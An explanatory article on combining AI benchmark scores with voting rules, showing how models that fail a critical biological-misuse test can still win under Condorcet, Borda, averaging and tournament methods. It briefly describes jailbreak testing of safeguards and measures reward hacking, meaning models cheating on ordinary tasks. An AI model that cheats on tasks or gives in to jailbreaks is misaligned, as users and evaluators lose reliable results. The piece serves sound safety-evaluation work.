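# Ranking AI models by voting rules when safety tests are incomplete: can a dangerous model come out on top?

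## Tests as voters, models as candidates

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the model's responses. A prominent model has scores from many benchmarks, and different models often score highest on different benchmarks. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual preferences into one collective decision, offers a way to combine these results. Each benchmark acts as a voter, each model is a candidate, and a voting rule picks the winner.

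The method is especially worrying when some of the benchmarks test for danger. Under most voting rules the majority prevails, so the other tests may outvote the one on which a model helped with a biological weapon. Evaluators also rarely run every model on every test, which makes the problem worse because the damaging result may be missing.

### Two kinds of test, and a table with holes

A capability test measures how well a model does something difficult. A well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many academic disciplines. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored a then-record 53 percent on it and refused to answer 9 percent of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

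A safety test measures how readily a model does harm or helps someone else do it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, includes a test of 54 models' safeguards against biological misuse. The testers ask each model for help with biological weapons using jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around its refusals. They then estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance is 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

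The table below combines some of Gray Swan's figures with results from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by subject experts, and its "refuse" score is the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses. Reward hacking means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan reports failure rates, which are subtracted from 100 here so that higher means safer in every column.

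| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | BioTIER-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.2 | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.7 | 96.7 | 98.9 | |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.0 | |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | | | 81.4 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | | about 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | | | | about 80 |

A cell can be empty even though someone ran the test. Gray Swan's summaries of its newest reports give three results per model, while the full report on GPT-6.2 Astra has sixteen. SecureBio also ran BioTIER on that model before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). But anyone who compares models from published summaries will find gaps like these, and the gaps are not random. In the table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks behind *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), results for popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

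### Why anyone wants a single answer

People combine test results because they have to act on them. A company buying access to a model, for example, has to choose one or a few. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index for such buyers, built from five evaluations. The index is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

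Other rankings are meant for the public. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages the scores from six tests, including one on virology and one that measures whether a model lies under pressure. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

Release decisions also draw on many results, but they end in a yes or a no. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, groups its capability evaluations by the risk level they help to assess, "High" or "Critical". This grouping doesn't require comparing the model with a rival's.

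### Who votes, and who stands

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares tests to voters and models to candidates. Each test ranks the models by score, and that ranking is its ballot. An aggregation rule combines all the ballots into one ranking.

A voter can be a single question as well as a whole benchmark. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats each question as a voter that ranks the models by how often they solve it over repeated attempts. The choice of voters determines how many votes each subject gets. If a buyer uses three coding tests and one biology test, coding gets three votes and biology gets one, regardless of how the models perform. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by sorting the tests into groups and dividing one vote among the members of each group,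 so the three coding tests would each get a third of a vote.

The analogy with elections is weaker here. Citizens have equal votes because they have equal standing, but a benchmark is a test that somebody wrote and somebody else selected, so it has no such claim to an equal vote. Whoever runs the comparison needs to justify giving a test of spreadsheet skills the same weight as a test of help with nerve agents.

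Each candidate, a row in the table, is a model with particular safeguards at a particular date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two are therefore different candidates on a biology safety test. A candidate can also change after the vote. SecureBio found that the BioTIER-refuse score of Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 percent to about 80 percent within roughly a month because the blocks around the model changed.

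### From the table to head-to-head results

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, using only the tests that both have taken. For models A and B, N(A, B) is the number of these tests on which A scores higher, and N(B, A) is the number on which B scores higher. A beats B if N(A, B) is larger than N(B, A), and the difference between them is the margin.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share three tests in the table. Astra scores higher on chemical misuse (98.6 against 97.7), biological misuse (97.1 against 96.7) and reward hacking (99.2 against 98.9), so it wins 3–0. Astra and Sol both beat Gemini 4 Neon 3–0. Gemini 4 Hydrogen shares only the reward-hacking test with these three models and loses to each of them 1–0. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Grok 4.7 1–0 on BioTIER. These results decide seven pairs. The other eight have no result because Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 share no test in the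 table with the other four models.

Only shared tests count because the alternatives all require filling in missing results. Scoring a blank as zero penalizes a model for a test that nobody gave it, and filling in an average or a prediction counts a guess as a vote. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, likewise compares AI agents on tasks that both have attempted. If the comparison is meant to cover an area where one agent has no results, Huang labels it "unsupported" unless the evaluator narrows the question. Pairwise majority on shared tests narrows the question implicitly. In this table, Astra's win over Hydrogen concerns only cheating on ordinary tasks, although it looks like a verdict on safety.

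A shared test must also be the same test, run under the same conditions. Two developers' separate in-house biology evaluations don't meet that requirement. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between developers.

Pairwise majority also ignores the size of a lead. Astra leads Sol by 0.4 points on biological misuse, and this counts as much as a lead of 40 would. Many such small leads are noise. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, and considered a winner dependable only if the gap was at least two percentage points and its 95 percent interval excluded zero. Thirty-nine of the 45 pairs did not meet this standard. All three leads in Astra's 3–0 win over Sol are below two points, so none would count under the same two-point minimum.

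### Tournaments, Condorcet winners and cycles

A tournament records one winner for every pair of models. Pairwise majority always produces a tournament if the number of tests is odd, every model has taken every test, and no test produces a tie. The table above gives only a partial tournament, in which some pairs are undecided.

A model that beats every other model is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed the idea. GPT-6.2 Astra is the Condorcet winner among the first four models in the table. The table does not show which model, if any, is the Condorcet winner among all six, because Astra has no result against Claude Opus 5.5. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

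Sometimes there is none even when every cell is full. Suppose three tests rank three models like this:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A | B | C |
| Reward hacking | B | C | A |
| Coding | C | A | B |

A ranks above B on biological misuse and coding, so A wins that pair 2–1. B beats C 2–1 on biological misuse and reward hacking, and C beats A 2–1 on reward hacking and coding. Each test ranks the three models in a consistent order, but the combined majority results form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

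Using more tests does not remove the problem. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four of them rank the models 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 then beats model 2 by 6–3, model 2 beats model 3 by 7–2, and model 3 beats model 1 by 5–4. Whichever model an evaluator picks, another model beats it on a majority of the tasks. Tournament solutions, which are rules for choosing a winning set from a tournament, exist largely to deal with such cases.

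### Points and averages

The Borda count avoids cycles by adding up points. With m models, each test gives m − 1 points to its first-placed model, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. In the nine-task example, model 1 comes first four times and second twice, so it scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 points. Model 2 also scores 10, and model 3 scores 7.

Several benchmark collections instead use the mean win rate, which is the chance that a model outranks a randomly drawn model on a randomly drawn test. Without ties, this is the Borda count on a different scale. A model's points on a test equal the number of models below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it has won. Dividing that total by the number of tests times the number of models, here 27, gives the win rates that Zhang and Hardt calculate, 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. The two measures are equivalent only when every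 model has taken every test. Otherwise, a sum of points penalises a model for each test it has missed, while an average over the tests it has taken does not.

The Borda count is not Condorcet-consistent, so a candidate that beats every rival head to head may not win outright. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary pentathlon in which competitor C beats both rivals head to head but only ties with A under the Borda count.

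The mean score is simpler still. It is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of tests. Critics make two main complaints about it. The first is that tests can use different scales. In the pentathlon, nobody can sensibly add baskets to seconds, although each event can still supply an order of finish. Benchmarks that all report percentages can have a similar problem, because scores may be more spread out on one test than on another. In the table above, the two models differ by about 19 points on BioTIER-refuse, while the widest gap on chemical misuse is 4.3. If those spreads were typical, an average of the two tests would mostly reflect BioTIER, even though nobody decided that it matters more. The second complaint is that one unusual task can give a system the highest average, which Rofin and colleagues cite among their reasons for using ranks.

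The case for ranks is weaker for safety than these complaints suggest. Ranks protect against outliers by ignoring the size of a score, but an extremely bad safety score may be the most important number in the table. Rofin and colleagues also object that averaging lets high performance on one task make up for low performance on another, but the Borda count and pairwise majority allow this too. All three rules are compensatory, and they differ only in what can offset a failure, which is points of score under averaging, places in a ranking under the Borda count, and tests won under pairwise majority.

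### "Best" and "good enough"

Voting rules can settle which of several models is best, but not whether a given model is good enough. A buyer may ask the first question, but a regulator, or a developer about to release a model, has to ask the second. Suppose every model's score on biological misuse dropped by 50 points. The models would keep their order on that test, so its ballot would not change, and any rule that uses only the ballots would pick the same winner. But no model would now meet a pass mark of 90 that several had met before.

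Evaluators know that the top-ranked model may still be unsafe. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ranked 24 models in 2024 by their mean score on five safety benchmarks and warned that even the best performers were "very likely to display unsafe behaviors". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI deliberately separated ranking models from judging whether their safeguards are adequate. It ranked four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably, and found that two held while two broke for under $300 each. It also published a minimal standard for safeguards, since the ranking would have had a first place even if all four models had broken.

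To ask whether a dangerous model can come out on top, we therefore need a definition of danger that does not depend on the ranking. A critical test has an absolute score as its pass mark, and failing it is enough reason on its own not to release a model. A dangerous model is one that fails at least one critical test, or would fail it if someone ran it, whatever its other scores. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "dangerous", and it is only as good as the tests. A model looks acceptable if the combined result puts it first, places it in the winning set, or ranks it above a rival that passes every critical test.

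A made-up case shows how the two can meet. Let the biology test be critical, with a pass mark of 95.

| Model | Biology refusals (critical) | Runs without cheating | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 97 | 88 |
| Y | 99 | 95 | 80 |
| Z | 98 | 90 | 85 |

X fails the biology test badly but still beats both Y and Z by 2–1, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest Borda count, with 4 points against 3 and 2 for the others. X has the lowest mean score, 81.7 against 91.3 for Y and 91.0 for Z, because the mean reflects how badly it failed. But ranking by mean doesn't reliably keep a failing model out of first place. If X had scored 94 on biology, which is still a fail, its mean would be 93.0 and it would rank first under all three rules.

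If the score of 60 is restored but nobody has published it, X beats both Y and Z 2–0 on the shared tests. Its mean over the two remaining tests is 92.5, higher than either rival's. The average therefore ranks X first instead of last, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

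## What can be proved when every comparison is known

A dangerous model can rank first even when every test result is known. Model X in the example above beat both its rivals before anyone hid its biology score. With a full table, though, we can prove which models each rule selects. Some failures depend on the choice of voting rule, and others occur under every rule that respects a majority.

### One critical test against four others

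Suppose there are five tests, and the one for biological misuse is critical, with a pass mark of 0.80. Model D is dangerous because it fails this test, with the lowest score of any model, but it comes first on the other four. D therefore beats every rival 4–1, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must select D alone.

Three first places out of five are enough for a majority, so D could come last on two critical tests and still beat every rival 3–2. Replacing the capability tests with more safety tests doesn't help either. If all five tests were critical, a model that came first on four and failed the fifth would still win 4–1.

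An evaluator could give the biology test extra votes. For that test to always outvote the other four, it would need more than half of the total, and it would then decide every comparison by itself. A model that refuses 99 percent of hazardous requests would beat one that refuses 98 percent, however much better the second model did on the other four tests.

Averaging can fail in the same way. If D scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.40 on the critical test, biological misuse, its mean is 0.872. A rival that scores 0.86 on every test passes the critical test but has a lower mean, so D ranks first. The rival would move ahead if D's biology score fell below 0.34, or if the weight on biology rose from 20 percent to just over 22 percent. But the weight needed depends on the scores. If D had scored 0.70 on biology, which is still a fail, it would be about 45 percent. No weight below 100 percent works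 for every table of scores, because a model can narrowly fail biology and lead by a lot on the other tests.

Under the Borda count, whether D wins can depend on how many other models are on the list, which is a general weakness of the method. With m models, D gets 4(m − 1) points. A rival that comes second to D on four tests and first on biology gets 4(m − 2) + (m − 1), which is 5m − 9. D wins if there are fewer than five models, ties if there are five, and loses by 20 points to 21 if there are six.

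### Five rules for dealing with a cycle

Condorcet-consistent rules all agree about D, but they differ when no model beats all the others. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task cycle, for example, model 1 beats model 2 by 6–3, model 2 beats model 3 by 7–2, and model 3 beats model 1 by 5–4.

Copeland's rule selects the models with the most head-to-head wins. In this cycle each model has one win, so all three tie.

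*Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2015) defines two other rules that also use the number of tests behind each win. The first, minimax (called maximin in the paper), selects the model whose worst head-to-head result is best. Model 1 gets 4 votes in its worst comparison, model 2 gets 3 and model 3 gets 2, so minimax selects model 1.

The second is ranked pairs, which goes through the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. Here it accepts model 2 over model 3 (7–2) and model 1 over model 2 (6–3), then discards model 3 over model 1 (5–4). This gives the ranking 1, 2, 3. A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance sets the order of equally lopsided results.

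The remaining two rules each return a set of models and do not use the margins. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Equivalently, it is the set of models that can reach every other model through a chain of wins. All three models belong to it here, because each can reach the other two by following the cycle.

Model A covers model B if A beats B and every model that B beats. The uncovered set contains the models that no other model covers. Equivalently, A is in the uncovered set if, for every other model B, A either beats B or beats a model that beats B. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use this condition to compute the set in *Tournament Solutions*. In a cycle of three, every model meets the condition, so the uncovered set also contains all three.

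All five rules use only which model wins each comparison or how many tests support the win, not which tests those are. Model 1 comes last on three of the nine tests. If those tests were critical and it failed them all, minimax and ranked pairs would still select it, and the other three rules would still include it among the winners.

All five rules are also Condorcet-consistent, as Brandt and Lederer (2021) note in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, and each selects D in the five-test example. D has the most wins. Its worst result is 4 votes, while no rival gets more than 1 vote against it. No model beats D, so no cycle can include it and ranked pairs accepts all its wins. Because D beats every other model, it is the only member of the top cycle and covers every rival.

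### A model that is worse on every test

The choice of rule does matter for a second kind of failure. Consider four models and three tests:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse (critical) | B | A | C | D |
| Reward hacking | A | C | D | B |
| Coding | C | D | B | A |

Let D again be the only model that fails the biology test. This time it has no strengths to make up for the failure, because C beats it on all three tests. The other five comparisons end 2–1: A beats C and D, B beats A, and C and D beat B.

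Even so, D is in the top cycle, because D beats B, B beats A, and A beats C. D can also win if an evaluator compares two models at a time and keeps the winner for the next round. A beats C in the first round, B beats A in the second, and D beats B in the third.

A company could easily follow this procedure without noticing. Suppose it uses model C and switches whenever a new release scores higher on most of its three tests. It replaces C with A, then A with B, then B with D. Each new model beats the previous one on two of the three tests, but the company ends up with D, which is dangerous and does worse than C on all three.

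Any member of a top cycle can win such a series if the order is right. When a top cycle has more than one member, we can always arrange all its members in a chain that starts with any model we choose, so that each beats the next. Running the comparisons from the end of the chain back to the start makes the chosen model the final winner. Models outside the top cycle can go first, since they lose to the first member they meet.

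Committees use a similar procedure to vote on amendments, but their members can look ahead. In the second round of this example, they could see that D would eventually win if they chose B, and that A would win if they chose A. Two of the three voters prefer A to D, so they would keep A. Brandt and colleagues report that with such strategic voters, this procedure always selects from the uncovered set. Benchmarks can't vote strategically, because their scores fix their ballots in every round.

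The uncovered set excludes D. D beats only B, and C beats both B and D, so C covers D. More generally, C covers D whenever C scores higher than D on every test. C then also scores higher than any third model on every test where D does, so C has a majority against every model that D has a majority against.

Economists call a model like D "Pareto-dominated". Brandt and colleagues cite a stronger result by Brandt and Geist. Among rules that use only the pattern of wins, called tournament solutions, the uncovered set is the largest that never selects a Pareto-dominated candidate. Any other tournament solution that always avoids such candidates therefore chooses from within the uncovered set.

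Copeland's rule does choose from it. Minimax and ranked pairs also exclude D, although they need the margins to do so. D gets no votes against C, so its minimax score is zero, while any model that isn't Pareto-dominated scores at least one. Ranked pairs accepts C's 3–0 win over D before any 2–1 result, so D cannot finish first.

| Rule | Nine-task cycle | Four models, three tests | D first on four tests of five |
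|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1, 2, 3 | A, C | D |
| Minimax | 1 | A, B, C | D |
| Ranked pairs | 1 | A, B or C, depending on the tie-break | D |
| Top cycle | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D | D |
| Uncovered set | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | D |

Brandt and Lederer say the top cycle's main disadvantage is that it can include Pareto-dominated candidates, but they consider this tolerable because it should rarely happen. With many voters, it is unlikely that all of them prefer one candidate to another. Most real elections also have a Condorcet winner, and then the top cycle contains only that candidate.

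The first reason is weak when the voters are tests, because a buyer may have only five benchmarks rather than thousands of voters, and a strong model can easily beat a weak one on all five. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon on every test they shared in the earlier table. The second reason is better, but it doesn't help if the Condorcet winner is itself dangerous.

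The top cycle also resists strategic voting, though this matters less here than in elections. Brandt and Lederer prove that, under mild conditions, it is the only rule based on head-to-head margins that gives voters no incentive to misreport their preferences. (They use a fairly weak definition of such an incentive, which suits rules that return sets.) Brandt and colleagues add that no tournament solution can both meet this standard and always exclude Pareto-dominated candidates. A benchmark has no stake in the result, so an evaluator loses little by giving up resistance to misreporting in order to exclude dominated candidates. The loss is greater if somebody with a stake, such as a developer, can influence a test's scores. Brandt and Lederer also mention a simple repair, which is to remove the Pareto-dominated candidates first and then take the top cycle of the rest.

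None of this rules out D in the five-test example, because D beats every rival on at least one test. Excluding Pareto-dominated models removes those a buyer would have no reason to choose, but a buyer is more likely to be tempted by a dangerous model that is otherwise the best available.

### Any pattern of wins can arise

McGarvey proved in 1953 that for every possible pattern of head-to-head wins, some set of rankings produces it. Logic alone therefore does not guarantee that real test results will avoid the awkward patterns in these examples.

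The proof constructs two tests for each pair of models. To make A beat B among four models, one test ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. A is ahead of B on both tests, while every other pair appears once in each order, so those votes cancel. Repeating this for every pair, with the intended winner in A's place and the loser in B's, produces the whole pattern. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m models, so the construction uses m(m − 1) tests, or 12 for four models.

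Each win in this construction has a margin of exactly two votes so, as Brandt and colleagues point out, one more voter cannot reverse any result, however that voter ranks the models. The extra voter could be the biology test. Any pattern of wins is therefore compatible with any ranking on one critical test, including a ranking that puts the overall winner last. Repeating the construction allows for more critical tests. Someone who sees only which model won each comparison, and not how many tests there were, learns nothing about how the models ranked on biological misuse.

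Minimax and ranked pairs also use margins, but margins are almost as unrestricted. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) cites a theorem by Debord that any set of winning margins can arise from some set of rankings, provided that the margins are all odd or all even. We can again fix the biology ranking first. Subtracting its votes from the target margins makes odd margins even and even margins odd, so the remaining margins still satisfy Debord's condition and some set of other tests will produce them. If we also know the number of tests, we can sometimes infer the biology result from the margins. A model that wins 5–0 on five tests must have been ahead on biology, but if it wins 4–1, the one test it lost could be any of the five.

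McGarvey's construction needs far more tests than necessary. Later mathematicians brought the number down to the order of m/log m (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026, *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*). Researchers are still working out exactly what small numbers of tests can produce. Three tests can produce every pattern on up to seven models, but not every pattern on eight. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) showed by computer that five tests can produce every pattern on 12 models, even if every win has to be 3–2. They also found patterns on 22 models that five tests cannot produce.

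A buyer who compares a dozen models on five benchmarks could therefore see any pattern. But McGarvey's theorem shows only what is possible, not how often cycles occur. The rankings in his construction are very unlike benchmark results, because half of the tests nearly reverse the order of the other half.

### How far the rules narrow the field

Rules that return a set are useful only if the set is small, and in theory it is often large. In a random tournament, where a coin flip decides each pair, the top cycle and the uncovered set almost always contain every model when there are enough models. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, generated 10,000 such tournaments at each of several sizes. With 50 or more candidates, the uncovered set nearly always contained all of them. The top cycle nearly always contained every candidate in much smaller tournaments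 too.

Even when the stronger candidate won each comparison with a probability of 70 percent, the uncovered set still excluded almost nobody from tournaments of 100 or more candidates. Saile and Suksompong also proved a more general result in which the odds vary from pair to pair. Let p be the smallest chance that any candidate has of beating any other, and n the number of candidates. If the results are independent, the top cycle almost always contains everyone in large tournaments as long as p shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For the uncovered set to do the same, p has to shrink more slowly than √(log n/n), so the uncovered set is considerably better at excluding weak candidates.

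A single upset can make the top cycle much larger than the uncovered set. Suppose there are 20 models, numbered from strongest to weakest, and the stronger model wins every comparison except that model 20 beats model 1. The top cycle contains all 20 models, because each model in between beats model 20, which beats model 1, which beats the rest. The uncovered set contains only models 1, 2 and 20. Model 2 covers models 3 to 19, but it doesn't cover model 20, because model 20 beats model 1, which model 2 loses to. Model 20 is therefore in the uncovered set even though it loses to 18 of its 19 rivals. Copeland's rule selects only models 1 and 2, which have 18 wins each.

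More selective rules also have drawbacks. *Tournament solutions* known to return small sets lack some of the consistency properties that theorists want, according to *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020). For example, Copeland's rule selects A and C in the four-model case above. If an evaluator drops the losers, B and D, and applies the rule again, it selects only A.

Condorcet winners are much more common in realistic data than in coin-flip tournaments, where the chance that ten models produce one is 10/2⁹, or about 2 percent. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2015) examined the 354 tournaments then available in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a Condorcet winner in all but nine. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although one of the tournaments had 242 candidates.

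Seedig also ran simulations with 51 voters and several models of how people form preferences. With at least ten candidates and reasonable settings, every tournament solution studied except the top cycle discarded at least 75 percent of the candidates on average. This was true even when each voter ranked the candidates at random.

The difference arises because a coin-flip tournament decides each pair independently, so A beating B and B beating C has no bearing on whether A beats C. But a voter who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, and that consistency carries over in part to the majority results. Real voters also tend to agree with one another. Both points should apply to benchmarks, since each benchmark ranks the models by score and strong models tend to do well on many benchmarks.

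Cycles still deserve some attention. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) cites evidence that evaluations of language models produce them, and develops a way to estimate the top cycle and uncovered set from uncertain comparisons. But of the 36 sets of human preferences it tested, only three had a winning set with more than one member that didn't include every candidate.

If benchmark results resemble these data, most comparisons will have a Condorcet winner, and the choice among the five rules will seldom matter. D needed a cycle to win in the second example, so wins like that should be rare. The problem in the first example can still occur in the usual case, because every Condorcet-consistent rule selects the Condorcet winner even if that model fails a critical test.

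### What the ballots leave out

Even the rules that use margins ignore how badly a model fails a test, because a margin between two models depends on how many tests each wins, not on the difference in their scores. If D comes last on biology, minimax and ranked pairs treat a score of 0.79, just under the pass mark, the same as a score of zero.

People who build rankings sometimes discard this information on purpose. In *LLM Swiss Round*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 29 language models on 38 benchmarks by turning the scores into wins and losses, regardless of margin. They wanted to avoid deciding whether a ten-point gain in mathematics is worth more than a five-point gain in coding.

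Like Rofin and colleagues, they objected that averages let a model make up for a basic failure, such as being unable to follow instructions. They instead simulate a contest with one benchmark per round. Models with equal records play each other, and after each round the system randomly eliminates some of the models with the fewest wins.

Under elimination, failing a test hurts a model much more early on than later. If the biology test came first, D would finish the round without a win and might be eliminated, but if it came last, D would keep all the wins it had already collected. The designers have avoided choosing weights for the tests, but they still have to choose an order, and that choice can matter just as much for a dangerous model.

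A tournament solution also cannot reject every candidate, because by definition it always selects at least one. A rule that selects only a Condorcet winner selects no model when none beats all the others, but this can happen whether or not the models are safe.

Adding an imaginary candidate called "none of these", which gets the lowest acceptable score on each test, is not enough to fix this. Suppose every real model fails the biology test but exceeds the acceptable level on the other four. Each model then beats "none of these" by four tests to one, so "none of these" comes last when it should win. A minimum standard avoids this because a model that fails it is removed before the voting starts.

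## Arrow's theorem and rankings that change when other models are added

Pairwise majority can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it can change the order of two models when other models are added. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, to avoid both faults, a rule based only on rankings must break some other condition that seems just as basic.

### Five modest conditions

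Arrow had people and policies in mind, but the theorem also applies to tests and models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it with five conditions. The table restates each one for tests and models and gives a rule that breaks only that condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for any rankings the tests might produce | Pairwise majority, used only where cycles cannot occur |
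| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority, used everywhere |
| Weak Pareto | If every test ranks A above B, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single test settles every comparison regardless of the other tests | Ranking by the biology test alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each test ranks A against B | The Borda count |

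By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all five conditions when there are three or more models. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks and identify independence as the condition that the mean win rate violates.

### Why the conditions collide

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves Arrow's theorem for three tests and three models by checking every rule that could work. More than 10¹⁶⁸ rules assign a combined ranking to each possible set of three rankings, but the Pareto condition and independence leave only eight to check.

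To see why, suppose that no test produces ties. Under independence, the order of A and B can depend only on which tests rank A higher. If all three tests rank the same model higher, the Pareto condition puts that model above the other. Otherwise, one test disagrees with the other two, and the rule has to determine which side prevails.

Under Arrow's conditions, a voting rule that lets one test overrule the others on one pair of models must let it do so on every pair. Suppose the biology test can put A above B even when the other two tests rank B above A. Now let biology rank the models C, A, B while the other two rank them B, C, A. All three tests rank C above A, so the result does too. The result also has A above B, so it must put C above B to avoid a cycle, although only biology ranks them that way. Similar steps show that biology can overrule the other two tests on every other pair.

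Each rule therefore comes down to three yes-or-no answers, one per test: does this test prevail when it stands alone? That makes eight rules.

- If no test prevails alone, the rule is pairwise majority, and the three-test table in the first section gives a cycle.
- If every test prevails alone, the minority always wins. The same table gives the same cycle in reverse.
- If exactly one test prevails alone, it is on the winning side of every comparison, which makes it a dictator. There are three such rules.
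- If exactly two tests prevail alone, the remaining test loses every comparison on which the tests disagree. There are three such rules.

The last group also produces cycles. Suppose the result reverses biology's order on every pair where the tests disagree. Let biology rank the models A, B, C; reward hacking rank them B, A, C; and coding rank them A, C, B. All three tests put A above C, so the result does too. The tests disagree on the other two pairs, so the result puts C above B and B above A. This is a cycle, so only the three dictatorships remain.

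With four tests there are 128 rules to check, and with five there are 32,768. D'Antoni proves that all of these rules except the dictatorships produce a cycle on some table. Zhang and Hardt give an older style of proof. It starts from the Pareto condition, which requires the ranking to follow any order that all the tests agree on. The proof then shows that if a group of two or more tests can fix the order in this way, so can a smaller group within it. Repeating this step leaves a single test, the dictator.

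### A theorem about consistency

None of the five conditions requires a pass mark or treats a critical test differently from any other. A ranking by coding score alone meets all of them except non-dictatorship, even though a model's biology result has no effect on it. An evaluator might also have good reason to break a condition. For example, one way to keep other tests from outvoting a critical test is to give it priority over all of them, but non-dictatorship rules this out.

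The theorem also doesn't show how often rules fail, as Zhang and Hardt point out. It proves that every rule fails on at least one possible table, but real benchmarks might never produce that table.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use ranks. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Benchmark results, however, start out as scores, and an evaluator has to discard information to turn them into ranks. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, which satisfies independence because two models' means stay the same when other models are added or removed, provided nobody rescales the scores to fit the list.

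The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Amartya Sen's finding that using numbers avoids the impossibility only if the numbers from different people are comparable. Averaging test scores therefore assumes that a point on biology is worth a definite number of points on coding. Even a consistent ranking can favor a dangerous model. In the previous section, D had a mean of 0.872 against 0.86 for a rival that passed the critical test, and no change to the other models on the list could reverse that order.

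Some philosophers doubt that the theorem applies to criteria. Susan Hurley argued, in a discussion of moral values, that a person can change their mind about a set of options but a criterion can rank them in only one way. It would then make no sense to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking, which is Arrow's "unrestricted domain" condition. The same could be said of a benchmark. The objection is fair for a buyer who needs a rule only for one finished table. It is weaker for a leaderboard, where somebody fixes the rule in advance and new models keep being added. Arrow imposed the condition because people choose the rule before they know the rankings.

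### How the rest of the list decides the winner

In the five-test example from the previous section, the Borda winner depends on how many models are listed, which violates independence. The safer rival, R, comes second to D on four tests and first on biology. The remaining models rank below both on those four tests and between R and D on biology.

| Models on the list | D's points | R's points | First place |
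|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 3 + 0 = 12 | 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 | D |
| 5 | 4 × 4 + 0 = 16 | 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 | Tie |
| 6 | 4 × 5 + 0 = 20 | 4 × 4 + 5 = 21 | R |

In all three rows, D ranks ahead of R on the same four tests and behind it on biology. The result changes because the Borda count adds up places. D is one place ahead on each of the four tests, while R's lead on biology grows by one place with every middling model ranked between them.

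Dropping two middling models from the original six therefore moves D from second place to first, even though no test has changed. There may be an innocent reason for dropping them, such as that they are no longer on sale.

Adding a model can help D too. Suppose a seventh model, E, comes second on the four tests, just behind D, and last on biology, the critical test. D now has 25 points and R has 22. Adding E puts D on top because it pushes R down a place on four tests. A developer could cause this by releasing a slightly weaker version of D with fewer safeguards.

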